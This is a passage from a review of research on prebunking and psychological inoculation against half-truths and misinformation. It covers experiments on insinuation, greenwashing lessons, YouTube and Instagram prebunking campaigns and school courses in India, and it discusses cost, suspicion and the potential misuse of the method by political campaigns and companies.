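| Unsupported inference | 24.8% |
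| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% |
| Authentic material in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Wrong attribution | 7.5% |

Unsupported inference and omission require no false statement, and together they make up 42 per cent. The share of half-truths could be lower, because a message in either group may also contain something false, or higher, because some of the material in the wrong context is accurate. Guo and colleagues likewise found, in a much larger collection, that distorting information was more common than inventing it. Fact-checkers chose the claims in both collections, so the shares don't measure how common half-truths are in everything people read.

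*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined news previews that mislead by omission and found that missing background was by far the most common cause. A European Commission survey of over 1,600 advertisements in 15 countries, cited by Timmons and colleagues, found that more than half made environmental claims that were vague, misleading or unfounded. That figure does not separate half-truths from false claims.

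Counting messages also gives little idea of their influence, because some reach a few hundred people and others reach millions. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand accounted for this in a 2024 study of Facebook in *Science*. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines and measured how the headlines affected the participants' intention to get vaccinated. From the results, they predicted the effect of 13,206 links about vaccines that had drawn many views in the first three months of 2021, then combined each link's predicted effect with the number of users who had seen it.

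Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 per cent. The headline about the doctor had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. According to estimates reported by CIDRAP, flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

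This is the strongest evidence that half-truths can do more harm than lies, but it doesn't compare the two exactly, because "unflagged" stories were not necessarily checked and found true. The totals are also predictions based on reactions to headlines, and someone who feels less inclined to get vaccinated may still do so.

Some of the unflagged stories were probably accurate reports that the public needed. Headlines had a larger effect the more strongly they suggested that the vaccine was harmful, and an accurate report of a real side effect would suggest that too. A doctor's unexplained death after vaccination is news, and the authorities were right to investigate it. If a prebunk taught people to dismiss such reports, they would be slower to learn about a real danger. It would do more good to tell people in advance that some deaths will follow vaccination by coincidence, and to explain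 how investigators find out whether there are more deaths than usual.

### When the true part comes first

Barchetti and colleagues tested the old idea that a lie is more convincing when it comes with some truth. They asked 383 students to rate 61 statements about sustainability and GMOs, and kept those that liberals and conservatives judged equally well. They joined pairs of these statements with the word "therefore" to make posts that nobody had seen before. In the first experiment, 287 people each read one post about sustainability and rated how truthful and honest it was on a seven-point scale.

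Participants rated posts higher when they opened with a true statement than when they opened with a false one. Whichever way the post opened, the truth of the second statement made no detectable difference, so participants rated a true statement followed by a false one about as highly as two true statements. They rated each post as a whole, so the experiment does not show that they believed the false conclusion.

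Next, the participants saw the post with a correction written on it in red. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, who devised this method, call it the Poison Parasite Counter. The "poison" is a counterargument, and the "parasite" is its resemblance to the original message, which should remind people of the counterargument whenever they see the original again. Participants then answered some questions about themselves and rated the original post a second time. Ratings fell by about the same amount for all four kinds of post, so those with a true opening were still rated higher.

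The second experiment, with 425 people and statements about GMOs, gave a less clear result. It included a test of how readily people find meaning in grand but empty sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Before the correction, only people who scored low on this test gave higher ratings to posts with a true opening, while everyone else rated the four kinds of post about equally. After the correction, the high scorers also favoured true openings. People with middling scores rated posts with two true statements above most of the others, so the correction may have improved their discernment, though this is only one subgroup in one experiment.

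None of the posts in the first experiment was sound. Even when both statements were true, they were unrelated and the "therefore" was wrong, so participants were right to lower their ratings. The equal fall in ratings therefore cannot show that the correction spread suspicion.

The experiments did not test a prebunk either, because everyone read and rated the post before seeing the correction. The correction could protect them only against meeting the same post again. Barchetti and colleagues recommend that a reply to a half-truth start with what is false in it. They did not compare replies, though, and their finding could support the opposite advice. If a true opening makes a whole message more believable, a reply that starts by admitting what is true might be more believable too.

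### Insinuation compared with open falsehood

Tay and colleagues had 735 American participants read one of three articles about fair trade. They tested a prebunk, shown before the article, and gave some people the same text afterwards as a debunk. One article was neutral, one insinuated that middlemen take the money, and one was openly false. The false article contained the same insinuations but also stated the claims outright, for example that up to 95 per cent of the extra money goes to bureaucracy and middlemen.

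The refutation warned that misinformation about fair trade was circulating. It stated the claim that middlemen take most of the money, said this was untrue, and described a large study of producers. It did say that fair trade may bring little benefit in some cases. It also explained how fake experts and anecdotes mislead people, because both misleading articles used them.

Afterwards, participants answered a questionnaire about fair trade, bid imaginary money for five products and wrote a social media post. The table shows how much each group differed from people who had read the neutral article, as an effect size (d). A larger number means the misleading article had more influence, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

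| Article and refutation | Questionnaire | Bids | Tone of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insinuation, no refutation | 1.39 | 0.22 (n.s.) | 0.37 |
| Insinuation, prebunk | 0.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.33 |
| Insinuation, debunk | 0.27 | 0.15 (n.s.) | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Open falsehood, no refutation | 1.54 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Open falsehood, prebunk | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Open falsehood, debunk | 0.67 | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.12 (n.s.) |

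On the questionnaire, the insinuating article had nearly as much influence as the openly false one, although it contained no literal falsehood. It did not appear harder to counter, although Tay and colleagues had predicted that it would be. The prebunk removed about 61 per cent of its effect and the debunk about 81 per cent, compared with 53 and 56 per cent for the openly false article. The higher percentages for insinuation may be due to chance, because the refutation's effect did not differ significantly between the two articles. Overall, people relied somewhat less on the misinformation when the article had only hinted at it.

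Their prediction about timing also failed. The debunk did better than the prebunk in the social media posts, and the questionnaire results were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Among people who had read the insinuating article, no measure showed a reliable difference between the debunk and the prebunk.

The effects on behaviour were weaker than those on beliefs. Insinuation did not reliably lower people's bids, and neither the articles nor the refutation affected how many participants asked where they could buy fair-trade products. The bids used imaginary money and nobody published the posts, so these results only approximate real behaviour.

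The openly false article contained everything in the insinuating one plus more, so readers may have relied on it more because it had more misleading material, rather than because it stated the claim outright. The refutation also closely matched both articles. It answered the conclusion that the insinuating article hinted at, within minutes of people reading it, and inoculation has generally worked best when the match is close.

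More importantly, nobody had to judge an accurate criticism of fair trade. The insinuating article correctly stated that not all of the extra money goes to farmers. The experiment cannot show whether people who had read the refutation would still have believed a sound report about where the rest goes.

### A lesson in greenwashing

The Irish trial by Timmons and colleagues did include sound claims, in the form of real advertisements. The researchers recruited 2,000 people to represent Ireland's adults. A group of 892 received a short lesson in the style of social media posts. It covered vague claims, flattering comparisons with something worse, and pictures of nature that make a product seem green. They then took a five-question quiz and saw the correct answers. Another 902 read an opinion piece about climate change, and the remaining 206 rated the brands without hearing about greenwashing.

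The first two groups judged whether each of six advertisements engaged in greenwashing. Three were misleading according to Britain's advertising regulator and independent reports. The researchers chose the other three as genuine examples because of the product, the company's record or the detail in the advertisement. The table shows the share of people who gave a rating of at least 4 out of 7. Since 4 is the midpoint, this includes people who were unsure.

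| Advertisement | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola (misleading) | 71.3% | 82.6% |
| Ryanair (misleading) | 67.2% | 73.3% |
| Alpro oat milk (misleading) | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| KeepCup (genuine) | 38.8% | 54.9% |
| Patagonia (genuine) | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Lush (genuine) | 45.3% | 44.5% |

The lesson made people more suspicious of Coca-Cola and Ryanair, but also of KeepCup, which makes reusable cups, and the clothing company Patagonia. Trust and willingness to buy fell for the same four brands. Ratings improved slightly for Lush, a cosmetics company, and did not change significantly for Alpro.

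On a simple average of each set of three, suspicion rose by about 6 percentage points for the misleading advertisements and 8 for the genuine ones. In signal detection terms, response bias shifted but discernment did not improve. These averages are only a rough guide. Timmons and colleagues analysed each advertisement separately because people who suspected one were not much more likely to suspect the others.

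People who took the lesson nevertheless felt they had learned to spot greenwashing. When asked at the end whether their understanding had improved, they gave an average rating of 5.73 out of 7. The comparison group averaged 5.12, even though it had received only a brief definition of greenwashing and an article on another subject. A campaign that asked its audience whether the lesson was useful would have got a very misleading answer.

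An earlier version of the lesson had looked much more successful. When the researchers tried it on 206 students, using six misleading advertisements and two genuine ones, it helped the students identify the misleading ones and did not change how they rated the genuine ones. The different result in the main trial could be due to the national sample or to the change of advertisements. Either way, two genuine advertisements were too few to reveal the problem.

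The mistakes about KeepCup and Patagonia were understandable. Both advertisements used pictures of nature, which the lesson had taught people to distrust, and these were the two least familiar brands. Participants may have applied the rule correctly and still reached the wrong answer. Alpro's advertisement made a vague claim, but it had the advantage of promoting a well-known product with lower emissions than dairy milk, and people may have judged the product rather than the wording.

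Earlier lessons on greenwashing also had mixed results. Timmons and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which a text about vague claims and misleading comparisons helped people judge advertisements for nappies but not for products such as hair conditioner. In 2021, Naderer and Opree found that a lesson helped people name the type of greenwashing in ten invented advertisements, which is a different skill from telling a misleading advertisement from a genuine one.

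Timmons and colleagues conclude that dealing with greenwashing will probably require regulation. Shoppers can't investigate how companies make every product or check more than 400 environmental labels. The lesson covered only tricks that the researchers thought an ordinary person could learn to notice, and people still struggled. General suspicion also harms companies that have paid to operate sustainably, especially new ones that shoppers don't know. The researchers therefore favour measures such as those in the European Union's then-proposed Green Claims Directive. Their argument is strongest for products, because a regulator can require a company to produce evidence for its claims.

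The trial used only six advertisements, and its result depends heavily on which three genuine ones the researchers chose. The misleading advertisements all came from better-known brands, so the trial cannot fully separate distrust of green claims from distrust of unfamiliar companies. It is good evidence that this kind of lesson can backfire, but it doesn't show how often that would happen across the market.

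Debunking one company's claims seems to be easier than teaching people to judge such claims in general. Brugman, van Huijstee and Droog (2026), in *Debunking the corporate paint shop*, showed 657 British participants an Instagram advertisement in which an invented clothing company boasted about its record on the environment, gender equality or child labour. Half of the participants then saw a debunk, which turned their view of the brand negative and left them with little wish to buy from it. There was therefore no sign of the usual continued influence effect, perhaps because participants had no earlier loyalty to an invented company.

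### Recognising missing context

A video about missing context has produced a more encouraging result. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 19,700 people aged 45 and over in autumn 2024. Some watched a video about decontextualisation (distorting information by removing it from its context). Others watched one about scapegoating or one about discrediting opponents, and a comparison group watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Everyone then rated manipulative items and sound items on the same subjects.

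The 50-second video on missing context made people slightly better at telling the relevant manipulative items from sound ones (d = 0.10). They did not rate the sound items as more manipulative than the comparison group did. A 20-second version had no significant effect on this measure.

The results were less favourable when people had to name the tactic or choose "None of the above". Viewers of the longer video were more likely to recognise when context was missing (d = 0.32), but also more likely to see a tactic in items that had none (d = 0.19). Whether the same people seem more suspicious therefore depends on the question. They had just learned the name of a tactic and may have chosen it more readily from a list.

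Missing context seems hard to spot in any case. On average, people correctly named the tactic for 36 per cent of the out-of-context items, compared with 53 per cent for scapegoating and 58 per cent for discrediting. Guessing among the four answers would give 25 per cent. The video on missing context also made viewers slightly less confident that they could detect manipulation, while the 50-second videos on the other two tactics made them more confident. Losing some confidence may be sensible after learning how much a message can leave out.

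The half-truths in the test were easier to detect than many real ones would be. One item from Biddlestone and colleagues shows a peaceful photograph under the headline "Violent protest against the law!" The photograph could be authentic, but the headline contradicts it, so people can find the problem from the item alone. To find the problem with the headline about the doctor, they would have needed information that was not on the screen.

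### What to put in a prebunk against a half-truth

Some evidence supports predicting the wrong conclusion, stating it openly and supplying the fact that the half-truth leaves out. The refutation by Tay and colleagues did this, and it worked at least as well against insinuation as against open falsehood. This suggests that inoculation can work against half-truths, but the evidence is one experiment on one topic, with no delay between the refutation and the article.

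There is less support for general lessons on how half-truths work. Someone who has learned that advertisers use pictures of nature still does not know what a particular advertisement leaves out. She can distrust it or look for the missing information, and the Irish trial suggests that many people will just distrust it. A lesson might do better if it taught people which questions to ask, such as how many cases there were in total or what the advertiser is comparing the product with. None of these experiments tested such a lesson on its own.

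A prebunk about seat belts, for example, should admit that some people have died in burning cars because they could not undo their belts. Otherwise, a reader who later sees the rescuer's video will decide that the prebunk was dishonest. After admitting this, the prebunk can give the facts about fire. To test it, researchers could wait a few weeks, then show some participants the rescuer's video and others an accurate recall notice for a faulty buckle. If the prebunk has improved their judgement, the first group will keep wearing their belts and the second will get the buckle replaced.

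## What happens outside the laboratory?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to read or watch a whole message and then answer questions. A public campaign has to reach people who can skip an advertisement after a few seconds. Those people then have to remember the lesson when they see something misleading and, ideally, act differently because of it. Researchers have tested these steps on real platforms and in people's homes. On the platforms, they are limited to the advertising system's tools, which often makes it hard to tell who was compared with whom.

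### Two videos as YouTube advertisements

The best-known field test used two of the five technique videos by Roozenbeek and colleagues. They had first tested each video in an online experiment with about 1,100 Americans. Participants watched either the technique video or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. The table shows how much better those who saw the technique video told the two kinds of post apart than the comparison group did (d).

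| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The effects were smaller on questions less closely related to what the videos taught. All five videos helped people recognise a technique, but the effect on what they would share was less than half as large. A repeat of the first experiment a year later found somewhat larger effects in the same order (0.67, 0.44 and 0.34).

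For the field test, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as advertisements before other YouTube videos. They targeted American adults who had recently watched political or news content. Over 15 days the advertisements reached about 5.4 million users, of whom 967,000, or 18 per cent, watched for at least 30 seconds.

YouTube asked a random 30 per cent of these viewers a single question within a day of the video, typically after 18 hours. The question was which technique a headline used, with four possible answers. One headline, for example, claimed that we must either improve education or deal with crime. Answers came from 11,432 viewers, about 4 per cent of those asked, and from 11,200 users who had not seen the videos.

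Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the gain as about 5 per cent. They measured it with h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of viewers who answered correctly and p₂ is the share in the comparison group. The value of h was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. An h of 0.09 corresponds to a gap between p₁ and p₂ of at most 4.5 percentage points.

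The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05). Both figures are far below the laboratory results for recognition, although h and d are not quite the same measure. The effect also varied by headline. It was largest for the one about education and crime (0.21) and almost zero for one about an airline's heartwarming treatment of its passengers (0.01). The makers of the video on emotional language were mainly concerned with language that stirs up anger or outrage, so viewers may not have thought to apply the lesson to a pleasant story.

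Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The viewers had chosen to keep watching for 30 seconds, while the comparison group included people who would have skipped the advertisement. People with the patience for an educational video may be better at such questions anyway. In addition, every headline contained a technique, so someone who had started to see emotional language everywhere would have scored well.

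### A larger effect on Instagram

In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) reported an effect almost five times as large from a much shorter video. The 19-second video warned about emotional manipulation, using an invented headline linking yoga to cancer as its example. In February 2025, it was shown to 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom.

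Between one and ten days later, users saw a poll with one fictitious headline and had to label it "fearmongering", the right answer, or "false dilemma". Of the 403 people who answered after watching the video, 59.6 per cent chose correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent of 403 people who had not seen it, a difference of 21 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 28).

Instagram does not let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers assigned them by birth month. Users born in April, July or October were the comparison group and did not get the video. Birth month is a sensible substitute for random assignment because it is unlikely to be related to how well people spot manipulation.

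Van der Linden and colleagues polled only those who had watched at least half of the video, about 45,000 people or 12 per cent of those it reached. They compared them with everyone they could reach in the other birth months, including those who would have scrolled past it. The two groups therefore no longer differed only by birth month.

The response rates suggest that the groups did differ. The researchers argue that any bias from choosing to answer the poll was the same in both groups, but about 0.9 per cent of the video's viewers answered, against 0.3 per cent of the comparison group. They also report that viewers were three times as likely to click on a link to learn more about the method, which they interpret as a change in behaviour. But both groups had about a third as many clicks as poll answers (147 and 127 clicks, with 403 answers each), so the viewers may simply have been people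 who respond to advertisements.

The comparison group's score is odd, since guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent. Some people may not have known what a false dilemma was. The researchers also put the correct answer on the left so that users would have to choose it deliberately, and careless taps may have landed on the wrong one. If so, part of the 21 points could reflect how much attention people paid to the poll. The poll used only one headline, so we can't tell whether another would have given a similar result. Without a sound headline for comparison, we also can't tell whether people's judgement improved or they just became more inclined to see fearmongering.

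Five months later the researchers ran the poll again, probably with mostly different people from the same two pools. Of 244 viewers, 66.4 per cent answered correctly, compared with 44.0 per cent of 432 others, a difference of 22 points. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easy to remember. That may help, but the effects of longer videos and texts fade within weeks in controlled experiments, and this difference had not shrunk. A permanent difference between people who watch such advertisements and people who don't would produce the same pattern.

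The video probably taught some people something, but the true effect is likely well below 21 points. A better test would show the comparison group an unrelated 19-second advertisement and poll only those who watched half of it. Polling everyone in both sets of birth months would be fairer still, but expensive. If only 12 per cent watched and gained 21 points, the average gain would be about 2.6 points, and the researchers would need roughly 7,600 answers from each group to detect it reliably.

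### From recognising manipulation to sharing less of it

Neither test measured what people did with real posts. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to do so on Twitter, now X. They identified accounts that had posted something flagged as misinformation and collected 967,640 of their followers. After a pilot in 2021, the main campaign in September 2022 covered two groups of about 324,000 accounts each. One group was meant to get a 30-second version of the video on emotional language, and the other a video about how children learn.

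The researchers then tracked how much anger, fear and sadness the accounts expressed in their own posts and in posts they shared, as well as the reliability of the news sites they linked to. They found no meaningful change. In the pilot, 0.47 per cent of the links each group posted went to unreliable sites. A follow-up survey on recognising manipulation showed no benefit either, but it had only 68 usable answers.

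The main reason for caution is that few of the accounts received the treatment. To protect privacy, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30 per cent of the accounts on the researchers' list and filled the rest of the audience with similar users. About a quarter of those targeted counted as having seen the video. So at most 7.5 per cent of the listed accounts saw it, and nobody knew which ones.

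If the video made its viewers post 10 per cent fewer angry messages, the drop across the whole list would be only 0.75 per cent. Detecting an effect diluted to 7.5 per cent of its size takes about 178 times as many people (1 divided by 0.075 squared). The 648,000 accounts in the main campaign therefore give about as much statistical power as 3,600 people in an experiment where everyone watches the assigned video. That is enough to detect a change in viewers' posting of about 0.1 standard deviations, but nothing much smaller. Even this is optimistic, because some comparison accounts may have seen the inoculation video too.

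The experiment shows that buying these advertisements did not noticeably change what people on the list posted, which is what a campaign's funder would want to know. The result makes it unlikely that watching the video has a large effect on sharing, but it does not rule out a smaller one, and Roozenbeek and colleagues do not claim that it does.

They also analysed the same data over different periods. Most emotions differed significantly between the groups over the whole period, but almost none did over the hour before and after the launch, and at intervals in between the differences changed direction. A researcher could have claimed success by picking the most favourable period. Anyone evaluating a campaign therefore needs to fix the period in advance, based on how long they expect the effect to last.

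Even a perfect experiment might find little effect on sharing, because a video can only reduce sharing under several conditions. The viewer must share misleading content, do so by mistake rather than out of loyalty or habit, pay attention to the video, and meet such content while the lesson is still fresh. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 viewers share misleading posts, 25 of them by mistake. If half of those 25 pay attention, and half of the attentive ones meet a misleading post in time, about six viewers in 1,000 could change what they share. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research suggesting that most people who share misinformation have political motives or do it out of habit. They conclude that such videos may do more good by protecting the many people who see misinformation than by restraining the few who spread it.

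### Games, home visits and school lessons

An advertisement can hold people's attention for only seconds, so some researchers have tried longer lessons. For *Find the Fake* (2024), Dugas, Pinzón and colleagues at the World Bank built a game played as a WhatsApp chat and tested it in Jordan in late 2022. They recruited adults through Facebook advertisements offering a chance to win about 100 dollars. Of 4,150 people assigned to a group, 2,851 finished.

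The full game took about ten minutes and covered emotional appeals, false experts and doctored images. Players judged messages with and without these techniques and got feedback after each answer. A second group played a shorter version in which all the messages used the techniques. A third group saw infographics with similar lessons, and a fourth saw infographics about road safety. A fifth group went straight to the test, which consisted of new headlines about COVID-19. The table gives the effects relative to the road-safety group, in standard deviations.

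| | Full game | Short game | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling misleading from sound headlines | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| Calling misleading headlines misinformation | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| Calling sound headlines misinformation | −0.22 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.08 (n.s.) |
| Willingness to share misleading headlines | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.12 (n.s.) |
| Willingness to share sound headlines | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.26 | −0.12 (n.s.) |

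The short game did better than the full game on misleading headlines, but its players also became less willing to share sound ones. Players of the full game did not, and they even became less likely to mistake sound headlines for misinformation. This is evidence that a lesson should include sound examples, and leaving them out saved only about three minutes.

Dugas and colleagues delivered the game through an app that people really use, but in other ways the study resembled a laboratory experiment. The players had volunteered for a game about spotting fakes, the test came immediately after the game, and the sharing was hypothetical.

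A much more demanding test took place in Bihar, India, during the 2019 general election. For *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2021) sent trained staff to people's homes for up to an hour. The staff showed residents how to trace a photograph's origin and use a fact-checking website, corrected four false political stories, and left a flyer with tips. A comparison group learned about plastic pollution. About two weeks later, after the vote but before the results, staff returned and asked 1,224 people which of 14 stories were false.

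The visit made no significant difference on average, but supporters of the ruling party, the BJP, became worse at identifying false stories that favoured their side, while other people improved.

The result deserves weight because 94.5 per cent of eligible people agreed to join the study, and staff found 94 per cent of the participants again for the second interview. Participants had limited room to improve, though. Badrinathan reports that they correctly identified 9.9 of the 12 false stories on average, and that for half of the stories, fewer than one in ten believed the false claim. The visit also combined corrections with practical skills, so the result provides little evidence about inoculation alone.

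More teaching seems to help. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, returned to Bihar with a course on health misinformation for 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. The state government offered it as an official course, with four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks and homework in between. Pupils in the comparison villages took classes in conversational English. The course improved pupils' ability to tell true from false information by 0.32 standard deviations.

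Four months later the researchers questioned 2,059 of the pupils again and found an effect of 0.26. The pupils were also better at judging political news (0.31), which the course had not covered, and their parents had improved too. This is stronger evidence of a lasting and transferable skill than any of the advertising tests provide. But the course taught scientific facts, practical skills and social norms together, so these results cannot be attributed to inoculation. Amar and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to adapt inoculation for offline use in India, which showed no effect.

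### Google's campaigns

The largest campaigns have come from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped make the five technique videos. An early one ran in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Google says the campaign reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in two weeks, and that in a survey afterwards, viewers were better at spotting the tactics. Fortune (2023) then reported plans for short videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok in Germany, with a campaign in India to follow.

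In May 2024, before the European Parliament elections, Google and Jigsaw launched a campaign across the European Union with the organisation Moonshot. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* describes the campaign's aim as helping people investigate what they see online and resist manipulation. Biddlestone and colleagues call it the largest prebunking campaign to date and report that it reached more than 120 million YouTube users.

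Biddlestone and colleagues tested videos from this campaign in 12 countries, but they showed them to survey participants in the autumn, after the election. Their results show what people can learn from the videos when they watch them in full. The campaign reached 120 million people, but neither that figure nor the surveys show how much those people learned. Multiplying the effect found in the surveys by 120 million would assume that everyone watched as attentively as the survey participants.

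Jigsaw also funded the Instagram campaign of February 2025. It is unclear whether it was still running campaigns of this kind in 2026.

### What a small effect is worth

Supporters of these campaigns argue that a small effect can be worthwhile if it reaches enough people cheaply. The sum is simple:

people helped = people reached × share who watch × gain among those who watch

cost per person helped = cost per viewer / gain among those who watch

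The YouTube campaign reached 5.4 million people, and 18 per cent of them watched. A gain of 4.5 percentage points among those viewers means it helped about 44,000 people. Each view of at least 30 seconds cost about 5 cents, so the total cost was roughly 48,000 dollars, or 1.10 dollars per person helped.

Estimates of a campaign's benefit can easily overlook how many of the people reached actually watch. Applying a gain of 4.5 percentage points to all 120 million people reached by the European campaign gives 5.4 million people helped. If only 18 per cent watched long enough to learn anything, the figure falls to just under a million.

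The Instagram advertisement cost only $8.25 for every thousand times it appeared. But it appeared almost 890,000 times and 45,000 people watched half of it, so the cost was about 16 cents for each of those viewers. On Twitter the cost was about 11 cents per counted view. These figures exclude the cost of making and testing the videos.

"Helped" here means only that the lesson enabled someone to name the technique in one headline, usually the next day. For the campaign to prevent that person from being misled, they must also remember the lesson when they see a post that would otherwise have fooled them, and then reject the post. Suppose a third of the 44,000 remember the lesson and a tenth of those reject the post. The campaign would then have protected about 1,500 people, at 33 dollars each. This may still be a good price for preventing someone from giving up their seat belt or refusing a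 vaccine, but no field test has measured either fraction.

The sum also leaves out any harm from added suspicion, which could outweigh a gain this small if most of what people read is reliable. The YouTube and Instagram tests included no reliable headlines, so they could not have detected such harm.

The cost per viewer may rise as a campaign grows. Advertising systems target the people most likely to respond, as van der Linden and colleagues point out about Meta, which owns Instagram. Later viewers could therefore cost more and learn less, and the people most often exposed to misleading content may be among the hardest to reach.

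### Why communicators seldom use the method

Inoculation is inexpensive, but it is not common among officials whose job is to inform the public. *Practical barriers to using psychological inoculation against misinformation* reports 11 interviews and a survey with 34 responses on why Australian biosecurity communicators, who deal with outbreaks of pests and of animal and plant diseases, don't use it more. False claims can do a lot of damage in their field because a few people who ignore the rules may undermine the response to an outbreak.

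The strongest barrier on average was that the communicators did not know the method or the evidence for it. They also worried that a prebunk might encourage people to spread the claim it was meant to counter, that their managers would not accept the risk, and that their organisation would seem to be producing propaganda. Once they had heard about the method, they wanted to learn more. With so few participants from one profession in one country, the study cannot show how common these concerns are elsewhere.

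Communicators' fear of looking like propagandists has some support. In the four-country experiment on prebunks and debunks, about a third of participants thought the prebunk was trying to manipulate them. The worry about spreading claims is harder to settle because the field tests did not measure whether anyone passed on the weakened examples. Training can deal with unfamiliarity, but some communicators also wanted to see the method work in a setting like their own, and an Instagram quiz about yoga headlines is very different from a disease outbreak on farms.

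The communicators recommended delivering inoculation face to face, perhaps through trusted third parties, although researchers mostly test it online. This might ease the fear of propaganda, since a farmer may accept a warning from the local vet that would sound self-serving coming from a government department. A conversation also lets people raise objections that the prebunk did not address.

But the evidence for this preference is thin. Badrinathan's home visits were face to face and did not work on average, and the school course that did work took six hours of teaching. Personal delivery also loses the low cost that makes a small effect worthwhile. If a visit costs 20 dollars, it has to help about 18 people to match the 1.10 dollars per person on YouTube, though it might teach them something more useful than how to name a technique. Biosecurity agencies could test this by having vets in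 some districts give farmers a short prebunk before the risky season, while vets elsewhere give the usual advice. They could then compare how many farmers in each group report suspicious symptoms and follow the rules on moving animals.

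## Who decides what is misleading, and can the method be misused?

A vet who warns farmers about a false claim must first decide that it is false. That decision is usually easy to defend when the claim is a rumour about animal disease. In politics and business, the people who choose which claims to warn about often have a stake in whether those claims are judged false, and they can prebunk a correct criticism in the same way as a false one.

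### Protecting candidates and companies

Election campaigns were an early setting for inoculation research. For *Efficacy of inoculation strategies in promoting resistance to political attack messages* (1990), Michael Pfau and colleagues mailed messages to potential voters in a Midwestern metropolitan area during the 1988 presidential campaign. Inoculation made political attacks less persuasive, and it worked better than refuting them afterward. In *The Efficacy of Inoculation in Televised Political Debates* (2004), Pfau and An found that inoculated supporters of a candidate were more resistant to the opponent's attacks in a debate.

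In these experiments, success meant that voters' opinions held steady. But if an attack advertisement correctly reports that a candidate voted to close a hospital, some supporters may have good reason to reconsider. If both campaigns inoculated their supporters, a debate would change fewer minds, regardless of which side had the better arguments.

Public relations researchers have adapted the method for companies. Boman (2023) studied how to protect organisations from astroturf attacks, in which a hidden sponsor poses as a grassroots movement. Earlier work had found that prebunking left an organisation better off after such an attack than staying silent, and Boman (2021) suggests that organisations watch for signs of an attack so they can reach the public first. Astroturf campaigns deceive people about who is behind them, so warning the public about one is justified. But a company is a poor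 judge of whether its critics are genuine, and angry customers who organise themselves can look much like a hired campaign.

Critics of business can use the method too. Boman cites research in which corporate front groups ran hidden campaigns, and revealing the groups' intent seemed to make them less persuasive. Researchers have also applied inoculation to opinions that no evidence could prove correct. Zhou and Shen list one such study, on public opinion about the future of Taiwan.

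Inoculation can probably make people resist a sound argument, at least for a while. Suppose a car maker knows that some of its seat-belt buckles jam. It sends customers a letter warning that they may hear frightening stories from people seeking compensation, quotes one vague complaint, and answers that seat belts save thousands of lives. Every sentence in the letter could be true. A customer who later reads a careful report on the buckles may take it for one of those stories and not have the car checked.

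Defenders can reply that advertising, statistics and rhetoric can also be misused, and nobody concludes that honest people should give them up. They can add that opponents of a sound argument cannot answer it well without lying or leaving something out, which others can expose. This reply has some merit, but exposure takes time. Unlike an ordinary advertisement, which adds an argument for people to weigh, an inoculation makes them give less weight to arguments they have not yet heard.

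The forewarning is the easiest part to abuse because it needs no facts, whereas a pre-emptive refutation contains a claim that someone can check. *When Truth Misleads* (Müller and Holzinger, 2026) argues that politicians can immunise their supporters against outside corrections by presenting mainstream sources as hostile. A supporter who expects journalists to lie about her candidate can explain away every critical report, whether or not it is true.

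The campaign studies measured only resistance, so they cannot show whether an honest inoculation also makes people resist sound arguments. A test like the one proposed for the seat-belt prebunk, where some people get a misleading message and others get a sound one, could answer this question.

### Techniques that honest people also use

Communicators can explain the techniques people use to mislead and let the audience decide which messages use them. This seems to avoid the problem of choosing which claims to refute, but it works only if the techniques distinguish misleading messages from honest ones, and several philosophers doubt that they do.

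In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) examine fallacies listed in critical thinking textbooks, such as appeals to authority and personal attacks. They describe a dilemma called the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition makes a fallacy clearly invalid, but then hardly anyone commits it. A looser definition fits many real arguments, but many of those are reasonable.

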